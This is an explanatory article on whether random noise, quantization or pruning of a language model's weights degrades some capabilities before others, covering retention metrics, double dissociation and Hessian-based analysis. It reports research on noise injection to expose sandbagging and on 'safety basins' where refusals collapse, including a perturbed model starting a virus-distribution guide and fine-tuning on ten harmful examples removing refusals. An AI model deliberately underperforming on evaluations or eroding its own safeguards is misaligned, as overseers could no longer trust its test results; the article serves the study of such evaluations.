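# Can random weight perturbation selectively degrade some capabilities while sparing others?

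## How weights are perturbed, and what counts as selective damage

Weight perturbation means changing the numbers inside a trained neural network without further training. Engineers do it when they round those numbers to save memory or delete some to make the model smaller. Researchers also add random noise to a network's weights to see how its performance changes. Almost any such change makes the network worse if it is large enough, but it is less obvious whether all its abilities decline together. A damaged language model might lose arithmetic, factual recall and grammar at about the same rate, or lose some well before others. One possible split matters particularly for AI safety. Long-horizon planning (work that succeeds only after many dependent steps), goal persistence (holding to a given goal despite distraction) and strategic behaviour might fail while routine competence (skill at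 short, familiar tasks) survives.

Nathan Helm-Burger raised an early version of the question on the forum LessWrong, where he proposed impairing a model by an adjustable amount and measuring how fragile each of its abilities is. If two models both get full marks on a test, impairing both would show which has the larger margin. He also proposed using the method for safety evaluation. An outside organisation would have access to a possibly dangerous model only through an interface that controlled how impaired it was. The testers would start with a badly impaired version and restore it step by step until it crossed some safety threshold. This plan is safe only if impairment degrades the dangerous abilities at least as fast as the abilities the testers measure.

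Helm-Burger added noise to a network's activations, the signals that pass through it, targeting the 2 or 3% of certain neurons that seemed tied to one topic, such as athletes or toxic comments. Performance fell smoothly as the noise grew, but no further on the chosen topic than on the others. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), including Helm-Burger, added noise to the weights instead to look for sandbagging, which is deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test.

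### Weights, and four ways to damage them

A neural network passes signals through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the products and outputs a function of the total. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors, and the weights stay fixed afterward. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion such numbers, nearly all of them weights, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. According to a rough breakdown in the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* guide, about half of a typical mid-sized language model's parameters are in the feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text on its own, and about 38% are in the attention layers, which carry information between pieces.

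Take a single weight of 0.0137 and consider what might happen to it.

- Gaussian noise adds a small random number from the bell-shaped normal distribution. The weight might become 0.0121 in one copy of the model and 0.0149 in another. Each sample of noise for the whole network is a draw, or seed, and each draw gives one perturbed copy.
- Quantization stores the weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to a nearby permitted value. If the permitted values lie 0.005 apart, 0.0137 becomes 0.015. Ordinary rounding involves no chance, so repeating it gives the same model again, although the rounding errors, taken together, can look a good deal like noise.
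- Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers to shrink the model. Our weight either becomes zero or stays as it was, and the person pruning normally tries to remove whatever matters least.
- Ablation also switches parts off, but the researcher picks the part in order to learn what depends on it, and hopes that something visible will break.

In small networks, the differences between these kinds of damage can matter little. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes work with Nick Chater in which removing random units, removing random connections, shrinking every weight by a common factor and adding random noise all produced very similar patterns of loss. However, removing connections moved a unit's total input steadily towards zero, whereas noise made it drift in either direction. Bullinaria's main example had only 100 hidden units (the units between input and output),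 so it is weak evidence about a network with billions of weights.

Researchers who choose noise today usually want fine control. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the effects of stroke on picture naming. They preferred noise to pruning or zeroing because they could increase it gradually and apply it one layer at a time, and because it made the network's signals less clear while preserving their overall statistics.

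### Absolute and relative noise

The simplest recipe for Gaussian noise is

new weight = old weight + σ × z

where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for every weight, and σ, sigma, is the noise scale. This is absolute noise, because σ is in the same units as the weights. Tice and colleagues worked this way. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five draws, and stopped there because their models became incoherent beyond it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the open model Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost as before at 0.01 in most random directions, at least on a test made of harmful requests. The models and tests differ, so there may be several reasons for the gap, but an obvious one to check is how large the weights were to begin with.

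A little algebra shows why that matters. Suppose a unit receives a list of signals x, and write ‖x‖ for the length of that list as a vector. Noise in the weights adds a random amount to the unit's total, with standard deviation σ‖x‖. If the original weights had no pattern at all, only a spread of s around zero, the total would have a typical size of s‖x‖. Divide one by the other and the signals cancel, leaving σ/s. Trained weights do have a pattern, so the useful part of the total can be a good deal larger than this and the network correspondingly tougher. Still, σ/s is a sensible first measure of how hard a matrix has been hit. Relative noise builds it into the recipe:

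new weight = old weight + r × s × z

Here s is the standard deviation of the weights in that particular matrix, and r is the noise scale as a share of it.

The relative σ is the absolute σ divided by the standard deviation of the matrix's weights. If that standard deviation is 0.02, an absolute σ of 0.001 is 5% noise and an absolute σ of 0.01 is 50% noise. A relative σ of 0.2 is an absolute σ of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. So noise reported as "sigma 0.2" may damage a model less than noise reported as "sigma 0.01", if the first is relative and the second is absolute.

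The choice between absolute and relative noise also affects which matrices are damaged most. An absolute σ of 0.001 is 2% noise in a matrix with a spread of 0.05 and 10% noise in one with a spread of 0.01. An ability that depends heavily on a matrix of small weights will therefore look unusually fragile under absolute noise but not under relative noise. Anyone who finds selective damage with one type of noise should try the other before drawing conclusions about the ability.

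Other conventions are also in use. Yang and colleagues multiplied each weight by one plus a normal draw, so larger weights tend to change more and zero weights stay at zero. Their σ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. If the weights centre on zero, that amounts to noise of 110 to 200% in the affected weights, though each setting perturbed only a chosen share of the units in one of forty layers. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) uses σ for the size of the noise added to a model's hidden states (its internal signals), relative to the size of those states. At σ = 0.2, accuracy stayed within 2 to 5% of normal, but this is weak evidence of what 20% noise in the weights would do.

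Within one recipe, draws at the same σ differ in direction but hardly in size. Absolute noise moves a model with N weights a total distance of about σ√N. For 7 billion weights and a σ of 0.001, that distance is about 84, and it varies from draw to draw by less than a thousandth of one percent. If two draws at the same σ harm different abilities, the size of the draws therefore can't explain the difference.

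### Measuring what survives

Raw scores can make a wrecked ability look half intact. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing. The *NoisyCoconut* experiments show the pattern one would expect: accuracy held steady under light noise, dropped steeply, then levelled off near random performance. Retention corrects for this by subtracting the chance level first:

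retention = (perturbed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

If a model scores 85% on such a test before the damage and 55% after, the raw ratio is 55/85, or 65%, but retention is (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 30/60, or 50%. If the same model drops from 80% to 40% on a mathematics test with free-form answers, where guessing earns almost nothing, retention is also 50%. Comparing raw ratios (65% against 50%) would make mathematics look more fragile, although both abilities have lost half of their above-chance score.

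If the original score was barely above chance, the denominator is tiny, so small changes in score cause large swings in retention. A perturbed model may also stop giving valid letters and score below chance, which makes retention negative and mixes lost knowledge with failure to format the answer. Sampling error also makes small differences unreliable. On a 100-question test, a score of 55% has a standard error of about 5 points, which becomes 8 points of retention in the example above, so a 10-point gap in retention between two abilities could easily be luck.

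In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) damaged a small network that had learned to form English plurals and past tenses, and gave each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score. The undamaged network got 20 of 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun was worth 5 percentage points. Some damaged copies scored above 100% because the damage happened to remove the cause of an error.

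### Selective on average, or selective draw by draw

"Noise harms some abilities more than others" can mean two different things. The table below shows retention figures for two imaginary networks, each tested on the same two tasks under three draws of noise at the same scale.

| | Network P: recall | Network P: planning | Network Q: recall | Network Q: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 82% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
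| Draw 2 | 78% | 48% | 50% | 90% |
| Draw 3 | 80% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean | 80% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Network P shows average selectivity. Planning loses more than recall on every draw, so someone who knew this could predict that the next draw would also damage planning more. Network Q shows single-draw selectivity. Draw 1 damages planning and draw 2 damages recall, but the average loss is the same for both. A researcher who tried only draw 1 would wrongly conclude that planning is fragile in Q.

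The gaps between the two retentions on each draw are 30, 30 and 30 points in P, and 40, −40 and 0 in Q. Average selectivity means the mean gap differs from zero. Single-draw selectivity means the gap varies between draws by more than sampling error would produce. A real network can have both, say a mean gap of 10 points with individual draws scattered widely around it. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports this kind of scatter in Qwen2.5 models, where individual random perturbations tended to improve some tasks and degrade others.

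The number of draws therefore matters a great deal. With gaps as scattered as Q's (a standard deviation of 40 points), the mean of three draws is uncertain by about 23 points, the mean of five by 18 and the mean of fifty by 6. How a study summarizes its draws matters too. Tice and colleagues kept the best result out of five because they wanted to know whether any draw would raise a suspiciously low score, but that result doesn't measure the average effect of noise.

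Psychologists who study brain injury have argued for decades over whether to average results across patients. Alfonso Caramazza held in 1986 that averaging makes sense only if all the patients have the same damage, and the field largely turned to studying single cases. Researchers who perturb weights at random have more freedom, because they can make as many damaged copies of the same model as their budget allows, then examine the average effect and the spread separately.

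### When the harder task fails first

Average selectivity, such as planning losing more than recall over hundreds of draws, does not show that planning relies on its own, more easily damaged parts of the network. A harder task will often fail first even when both tasks use exactly the same parts. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare this to walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run at all, because running puts more strain on the same legs, heart and lungs.

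The psychologist Karl Lashley reported something similar in rats around 1930. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. Later neuropsychologists called such a pattern a resource artefact; a plainer name is "difficulty confound".

Bullinaria's simulations show how random noise can damage some items more than others. Training leaves the outputs for frequent or rule-following items far from the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, and those for rare or irregular items close to it. When noise shifts all the outputs, those closest to the boundary tend to cross it first. This can happen even when the items depend on the same weights. For example, suppose the shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer becomes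 wrong when its output shifts past its margin, the distance to the boundary. An item with a margin of 3 then fails about 0.1% of the time, and one with a margin of 1 fails about 16% of the time. Doubling the noise raises these rates to about 7% and 31%.

A much larger model shows signs of this. Yang and colleagues added noise to LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can describe images, and had it name the 175 pictures in a clinical test that 88 stroke patients had also taken. They sorted the responses into eight categories, such as correct answers and confusions of meaning. In six of the eight, the pictures that drew a given response from the noisy model tended to draw it from the patients too (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). So what noise breaks first depends at least partly on the picture. Splitting their 50 seeds into two halves gave almost identical results (reliability above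 0.998), but this is weaker evidence about single draws than it appears, because each half already averages over millions of naming attempts.

Neuropsychologists addressed the difficulty confound with the double dissociation, which Hans-Lukas Teuber defined in 1955. In a double dissociation, damage A harms task 2 but spares task 1, and damage B does the reverse. Chater and Ganis use the example of broken limbs. A broken leg stops you running but not throwing, and a broken arm stops you throwing but not running. Walking and running don't show a double dissociation, because an injury that stops someone walking will also stop them running.

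*Double Dissociation* (Martin Davies, 2010) describes two patients with opposite memory impairments. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the standard theory of the 1960s, in which everything reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything short-term memory did and more. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described KF, who could repeat only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. Under the theory, such poor short-term memory should have impaired learning, and Shallice later admitted he had told Warrington the case was theoretically impossible.

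Suppose two scores both depend on a single quantity, such as the amount of working machinery left, and neither score ever rises when this quantity falls. If copy A beats copy B on task 1, A must have more of the quantity, but if B also beats A on task 2, B must have more. Both can't be true, so a single quantity can't explain both results. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a formal version of this argument.

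The proof requires each of the two copies to score higher than the other on one task, which is Shallice's stricter test as Davies sets it out. Suppose recall resists mild damage and then collapses, while planning declines steadily. A lightly damaged copy might score 95 on recall and 70 on planning, and a badly damaged one 10 on recall and 40 on planning. These scores can look like a double dissociation, because the first copy is better at recall than planning and the second is better at planning than recall. They fail the test because the lightly damaged copy scores higher on both tasks, so the difference in the amount of damage is enough to explain them. Anyone who compares models at two different noise scales could make this mistake.

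Even a proper crossing does not prove that the network has separate parts for the two tasks. Davies treats that conclusion as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation could overturn. Two components might both serve both tasks, with recall depending more on one and planning more on the other, and partial damage to each would then produce the crossing. Chater and Ganis give another counterexample, a circuit of seven logic gates that can either repeat its input or hold an earlier value. When they damaged it in every way they could, five lesions abolished only the repeating, nine only the holding, and sixteen both, although no part of the circuit belonged to one task alone. Chance can also produce a crossing, as Juola and Plunkett showed when they got opposite deficits from equally severe random lesions of a single network. Draws 1 and 2 of the imaginary network Q pass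 Shallice's test, but they would be weak evidence that Q has a planning module.

Selective damage is in some ways easier to interpret in a language model than in a person. Neuropsychologists have to assume that everyone's mind had the same structure before the injury, and that the brain did not reorganise itself afterwards. Both assumptions hold for copies of one model, which are identical before noise is added and cannot reorganise while their weights are frozen. Another usual assumption, that damage only takes abilities away, holds less well for models because random noise sometimes raises a score.

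Average selectivity would be enough to answer the practical question of whether noise weakens planning before routine skills, even without evidence that the two use separate machinery. Difficulty is still a possible confound. If planning fails first only because it is hard, then hard arithmetic and recall of obscure facts should fail along with it, and the effect would not be specific to planning. The obvious control is to compare a planning task with a short task on which the undamaged model scores equally well. This control is imperfect because the model can start at 85% on both tasks but have much smaller margins behind its correct answers on one of them.

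## The view that capabilities survive together and fail together

Random noise disturbs the weights that a model uses for arithmetic about as much as those it uses for grammar. Many of these are the same weights, because everything the model writes passes through the same layers. This suggests that planning and routine competence both survive up to the same noise scale and collapse beyond it, so no noise scale removes one and leaves the other.

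The best evidence for this view comes from *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* by Chen and colleagues. A model's loss measures how badly it does at something. Its loss landscape gives the loss at every possible setting of the weights, as a relief map gives the height of every point on the ground. Chen and colleagues found that a trained model sits in what they call a basin, which has a wide, flat floor and steep sides.

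### Four abilities along random directions

Chen and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on four benchmarks. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, to represent basic ability. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval short programming problems, and AdvBench harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

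To explore one direction, the researchers drew a random number for every weight, then tested the model with that same set of numbers added at different scales. The absolute noise scale is σ, and a negative σ subtracts the noise. Performance stayed almost constant within a certain range of σ, but beyond it the models rapidly lost all four abilities. The range grew with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was small at 0.5 billion parameters, larger at 7 billion, and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion as at 7 billion.

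One direction is a tiny sample of a space with 7 billion dimensions, so Chen and colleagues added a statistical test. They used the Clopper-Pearson bound, which converts the number of successes in a sample into a lower limit on the true success rate. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. If only 90% of directions left the score unchanged, the chance of picking 44 of them in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 44, or just under 1%. So 44 draws without a failure would be enough to support the claim, however many weights the model has. Up to 10% of directions could still degrade safety, and the result covers only the refusal of harmful requests, not the other three abilities.

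The plots of the four abilities are good evidence of where each score starts to fall, but not of how much of it remains. Chen and colleagues rescaled each curve so that the best score in the sweep became a loss of 0 and the worst became a loss of 1. An ability that fell from 80% to 60% would therefore look as degraded as one that fell from 80% to 0%.

### Safety basins

The idea of a basin came from earlier work on safety. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna). They scaled the noise in each layer to the overall size of that layer's weights, so a setting of 0.25 means noise roughly 25% as large as the weights. At each setting they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted how many it failed to refuse. All four models stayed about as safe as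 the originals in a region around the original weights. Outside that region, their refusals collapsed almost all at once.

*AsFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), turned this into a formal definition. The weights can move along two random directions, up to a maximum distance in each. The safety basin is the set of points in that range where the model's harmfulness score stays below a chosen threshold. Its size depends on the threshold and the test, so the same weights could have a wider basin for one set of requests than for another.

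Peng and colleagues also found that different random draws gave similar results. They summarized each sweep by its average safety margin, and for LLaMA2 the mean over three directions was close to the mean over eight. Draws should agree like this if random damage is general, but averaging over a whole sweep could hide differences in where each draw reaches the edge of the basin. Like Chen and colleagues, they found a wider basin in a larger model, in this case the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 compared with the 7-billion one.

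The two studies disagree about other abilities. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2 on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) along a single random direction. The scores changed gradually, without a flat region or a sharp drop, and the curves had different shapes. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues found a basin for all four abilities they tested and attributed the disagreement to how the two studies scored their tests. The three-subject experiment is fairly weak evidence either way, because it used one direction and the algebra test has only 100 questions.

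### What noise does to one ability's loss

A short calculation shows what the general view requires. Write θ for the full list of the model's N weights, ε for the list of random changes, and L(θ) for the loss on one ability, such as recall. For small changes, the loss after the damage is approximately

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

- g is the gradient, a list with one slope per weight. Each slope gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The first-order term g·ε multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results.
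- H is the Hessian, an N-by-N table of curvatures. The entry in row i and column j gives how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The second-order term, ½ εᵀHε, multiplies every entry by the changes in its two weights, adds everything up and halves the total.

Now average over many draws of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each change is as likely to be positive as negative, so the first-order term averages to zero. In the second-order term, the changes in two different weights are independent, so their product also averages to zero. Only the products of a weight's change with itself remain, and these average σ². The result is

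average change in loss ≈ ½ σ² × trace(H)

The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, or in other words the ability's total curvature over all the weights.

The first-order term does not vanish within a single draw. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) includes the result that, for a fixed gradient g, the term g·ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The number of weights affects this standard deviation only through ‖g‖, so a model with more weights does not necessarily average the term away.

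Training reduces the total loss over all kinds of text. Even at a perfect minimum of that total, the gradients for recall and planning only have to cancel out, so each can be nonzero. A small change to the weights could still improve recall while making planning worse, which is one reason a small random perturbation sometimes raises a score.

In an imaginary model, recall and planning each have a gradient of length 20, and the two gradients are at right angles. The trace of the Hessian is 40,000 for recall and 120,000 for planning.

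| Noise scale σ | Typical first-order shift, either ability | Average rise in recall loss | Average rise in planning loss | Draws that harm recall more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | ±0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | about 1 in 4 |
| 0.001 | ±0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | about 1 in 13 |
| 0.002 | ±0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | about 1 in 430 |

At σ = 0.001, the average rise for planning is ½ × 0.000001 × 120,000 = 0.06, which is 0.04 more than the average rise for recall. This gap varies between draws with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the difference between the gradients, which is 0.001 × 28.3, or about 0.028. Recall degrades more than planning when the gap is more than 1.4 standard deviations below its average, which happens in about 8% of draws.

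Doubling σ doubles the first-order shifts but quadruples the average damage. So in this model, light noise produces mostly single-draw selectivity and heavier noise mostly average selectivity. To second order, average selectivity in loss requires the traces to differ. If both were 40,000, the average gap would be zero at every noise scale, but individual draws would still raise one ability's loss more than the other's.

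The view that capabilities survive and fail together requires their Hessian traces to be roughly equal. There is no obvious reason why training would make them so, since it reduces the total loss and doesn't directly equalize the curvature for each capability. How the traces compare also depends on the kind of noise, because relative noise multiplies each matrix's contribution to the trace by the square of the spread of that matrix's weights.

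Reversing the sign of the noise helps separate the two terms. It flips the first-order term but leaves the second-order term unchanged, so averaging the losses at +ε and −ε cancels the first and keeps the second. In an example from Peng and colleagues, LLaMA2 at a setting of −0.25 correctly worked out a startup's spending over two years but also began writing a guide to distributing computer viruses. With the sign reversed, at +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but failed to solve the spending problem. The two perturbations were the same size, so their direction must have mattered. However, these are single answers to two prompts, and 25% noise is probably too large for a second-order approximation.

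### Random directions and the worst direction

A model's performance can stay flat in nearly every random direction and still drop sharply a short distance away in a particular one. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, they found the landscape consistently steep. For Qwen2.5-7B they put the basin's size at σ = 0.003 (more cautious than the 0.01 that its safety score survived), which is a distance of about 251 in weight space. Their theory rules out harm in every direction only up to a distance of 0.1.

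Both can be true because the Hessian's eigenvalues are very uneven. They are the curvatures of the loss along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and they add up to the trace. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* describes how trained networks, including language models, usually have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. Moving the weights a distance ρ along the direction of highest curvature raises the second-order loss by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, while random noise of the same length raises it, on average, by ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue.

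Suppose the planning ability in the example belongs to a model with 7 billion weights. The mean eigenvalue is 120,000 divided by 7 billion, or about 0.000017. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, a perturbation along the steepest direction does nearly six million times as much second-order damage as random noise of the same length. Researchers therefore need separate terms for curvature in the steepest direction and curvature in most directions. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the largest eigenvalue and "wide" for a basin in which the loss rises slowly in most directions, so a basin can be both wide and sharp.

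The same pattern affects how closely random draws agree. If an ability's curvature is spread evenly across 1,000 directions, the second-order damage typically varies by about 4.5% from draw to draw. If it is concentrated in ten directions, the variation is about 45%. The agreement that supports the general view should therefore be strongest for abilities whose curvature is spread across many directions, and weaker when a few very steep directions dominate.

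Fine-tuning gives a practical example of a harmful direction. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench moved its weights by only 27, about a ninth of the basin's size. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on just ten harmful examples, and the share of 80 harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from almost none to 90%. Training can leave the basin over a short distance because, unlike random noise, it follows the gradient of the loss.

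In *AsFT*, moving a model's weights along the difference between their aligned and unaligned versions largely preserved safety, but small moves in a harmful direction perpendicular to that difference sharply reduced it. The harmful direction must be special in some way besides being perpendicular, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, and most random directions are harmless.

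A direction in weight space that removes planning and spares everything else may therefore exist, but random noise is a poor way to find it. Noise at σ = 0.001 moves a 7-billion-weight model a total distance of about 84, but only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance.

### Whether the edges line up

Chen and colleagues' own data contradict the strict claim that all abilities fail together, because the flat regions have different widths. In the Llama and Qwen models, coding has a narrower region than the other abilities, so it starts to fail at a lower noise scale. In the Mistral model, safety has the narrowest region. Each model therefore shows some selectivity, but the order in which abilities fail differs between models, which is evidence against any simple rule such as "safety always fails first".

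Some of the difference may come from how researchers prompt the models. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, from an earlier Mistral model, its average safety margin fell from 74 to 21 on a 100-point scale. The same change lowered LLaMA2's margin by less than 5 points. A narrow safety region might therefore reflect a particular combination of weights and instructions more than refusal as an ability.

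Peng and colleagues also found that LLaMA2 kept writing fluently at noise levels where it no longer refused harmful requests, at least along the direction they tested. Its fluency broke down only beyond a setting of about 0.4. It is hard to imagine fluency failing first, since a model that can't form sentences can't properly refuse, do arithmetic or plan either. Because capabilities share machinery, they all fail beyond some noise level, but some can fail well before that.

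A flat score can also hide changes in behaviour. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Four of six worked on the original LLaMA2, but they were much less effective on some slightly perturbed copies. The same small perturbations made hardly any difference on ordinary harmful requests. Presumably the ordinary requests had large margins and the jailbreaks, which only just worked, had small ones. If a model passes a benchmark's items by large margins, its score will stay flat until the noise is large enough to overcome them.

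Margins may also help explain the cliffs, because a generated answer can stay correct until the damage reaches some threshold. The second-order calculation does not predict cliffs, since it gives a loss that rises smoothly with σ². Chen and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation, but they hypothesize that large models have many equivalent settings of the weights. For example, reordering the units in a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. If enough of these settings lie close together, they could merge into a flat floor in the loss.

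Steep edges make small differences in width important. Suppose coding collapses at σ = 0.005 and mathematics at σ = 0.006. At σ = 0.0055, a model could have lost nearly all its coding ability and none of its mathematics, even though the two seem to fail almost together on a plot from 0 to 0.01. A coarse sweep could easily miss the range between the two collapses.

Similar widths can also conceal large differences in curvature. If an ability fails when its average loss has risen by some amount D, setting ½σ² × trace(H) equal to D gives

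σ at failure = √(2D / trace(H))

With D = 0.5, recall in the imaginary model fails at σ = 0.005 and planning at about 0.0029. Planning has three times the curvature, but recall tolerates only about 1.7 times as much noise, because the σ at which an ability fails varies with the inverse square root of its curvature. This helps explain how four abilities could have quite different traces and still appear to share one basin.

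The four benchmarks contain only short tasks, so none of them measures the noise scale at which long-horizon planning fails. Planning would fail at half the noise scale that recall does if it had four times the trace and could tolerate the same rise in loss. It would also fail at half the noise scale with the same trace if it could tolerate only a quarter of the rise, perhaps because one bad step ruins the whole task.

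## The view that some kinds of capability fail at lower noise than others

On a rival view, some kinds of capability reliably lose more than others at the same noise scale, even though the order in which abilities failed differed between Chen and colleagues' models. By the loss calculation, the more fragile kinds would need to have consistently larger Hessian traces across models. If planning is one of them, noise could weaken it while leaving simpler skills usable.

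### Instruction following and mathematics under random noise

In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested four families of capability. At a relative σ of 0.2, the model retained 82.2% of its score on IFEval but only 45.1% of its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.

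This is the most direct evidence for average selectivity, because the damage was random noise and the gap is 37 points. But it comes from one model, and a p-value of 0.033 is not very strong evidence. If noise had no selective effect, a difference this large would appear about one time in thirty. Four families make six pairs, so comparing them all gives up to a one in five chance of finding at least one such difference by luck.

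The two tests also differ in how much error they tolerate. A response can ramble and still pass IFEval if it meets the formal demands, whereas one wrong step usually ruins a GSM8K solution. Suppose the noisy model can still do 85% of the single steps it could do before. It would then still solve a five-step problem with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%, which is very close to the share of GSM8K performance that remained. So noise might degrade every small skill by a similar proportion, and mathematics might look fragile only because each problem requires several of them.

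Refusal of harmful requests varied much more between draws than the other capabilities did. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 67.6%, compared with less than 13% for the others. If the mean score were 50%, the standard deviation would be about 34 points for refusal and less than 6.5 points for the others. An average over draws therefore predicts the next draw's effect on instruction following or mathematics far better than its effect on refusal, which it predicts very poorly.

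### When a format failure looks like a lost capability

Badkur and Dak also added noise to one component at a time. Damage to different components appeared to harm different types of capability, but most of this apparent difference came from how the tests were scored. In a control, they scored the same test, MMLU, in two ways. With a σ of 2.0 on the attention weights of layer 29, the model retained 47.4% by one method and 4.4% by the other.

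Likelihood scoring gave the 47.4% result. A program gives the model a question, reads the probability the model assigns to each of the four options, and takes the most probable option as its answer, so the model writes nothing. The 4.4% result came from generation scoring, in which the model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. A program then searches the response for an answer and marks it wrong if it finds no recognizable one. In this experiment, the program found no answer in 93.1% of responses.

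Suppose the right option is B. Before the noise, the model gives B a probability of 90% and the other letters a few percent each. After the noise, it gives 30% to a comma, 20% to the word "the", 0.4% to B, 0.2% to A and 0.1% each to C and D. Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, and B is still the most likely of them, so the item counts as correct. Under generation scoring, the model writes a comma, probably continues with nonsense, and gets the item wrong.

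Neither figure is a good measure of how much knowledge survived. If the undamaged model scored 68% on MMLU and both figures are plain ratios to that score, the noisy model scored about 32% by likelihood and 3% by generation. The likelihood score is only 7 points better than guessing, so the model kept about 17% of its original margin over chance. Only 6.9% of its generated responses were readable, so about 43% of the readable answers were correct. The readable responses may be untypical, but 43% is still too high for a model with no remaining knowledge.

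Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured how often a damaged model can still choose the right answer when it can no longer write it. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, a standard pruning method, and tested it on 200 questions in each of several languages. They counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly both by writing the answer and by choosing among four options. After pruning, the model could choose the right answer but not write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. A model that had lost every answer would still choose correctly about a quarter of the time, so guessing alone could explain the English figure but not the Swahili and Bengali ones.

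In most of these cases the right answer had dropped only a few places in the model's ranking, and its first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which counted as an error though it is vaguer but hardly false. Pruning reduced greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when Wen and colleagues let the model answer each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, the share of questions it got right at least once fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

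Some of the loss seems to be real. In Bengali and Telugu, ten attempts recovered only 12% of the answers that the pruned model had missed, compared with 59% in Swahili. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to choose the right answer as well as to write it. But the general gap between choosing and writing also appeared in Mistral and Phi-3 models. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) attributes the gap to the way pruning shifts the probabilities at each token, with the shifts persisting from one step of writing to the next. A test that uses only one set of probabilities avoids most of this effect.

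Comparing a likelihood-scored knowledge test with a generated mathematics test will therefore show more harm to mathematics, even if noise harms both abilities equally. This objection applies less to a comparison of IFEval and GSM8K, because the model has to write a response for both. But the GSM8K scorer has to extract a final number, so a model that reached the right number but presented it strangely would fail. Counting the responses the scorer can't read at each noise scale would show how much of the drop in GSM8K scores came from presentation.

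### The errors of damaged models and of aphasic patients

Two groups of researchers studied the kinds of mistakes that damaged models make and compared them with aphasia, the loss of language that follows some strokes and other brain injuries. Benchmark scores don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes, because they record only whether an answer is right.

In the picture-naming experiment by Yang and colleagues, the type of error changed as the noise grew. The mildest settings reduced LLaVA's correct answers by 5 to 10 percentage points. Related words, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, tended to appear under the same settings as correct answers. At the most severe settings, only 10 to 25% of answers were correct, and most of the rest were invented words or no response. The model's output probabilities flattened gradually. They were sharply peaked when it named a picture correctly, flatter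 when it chose a related word, and nearly uniform when it invented a word. This flattening alone may produce what looks like a series of distinct impairments.

Yang and colleagues predicted that LLaVA's errors would not match patients' errors where sound is the cause. A person naming a picture has to find a word and then assemble its sounds, while LLaVA finds a word and writes it as text fragments, with no stage that handles sounds. The results fit this prediction for real words that sound like the target ("mat" for "cat") and for invented words unrelated to it. Across the 175 pictures, the rank correlations between model and patients for these errors were 0.11 and 0.08 respectively, neither distinguishable from zero.

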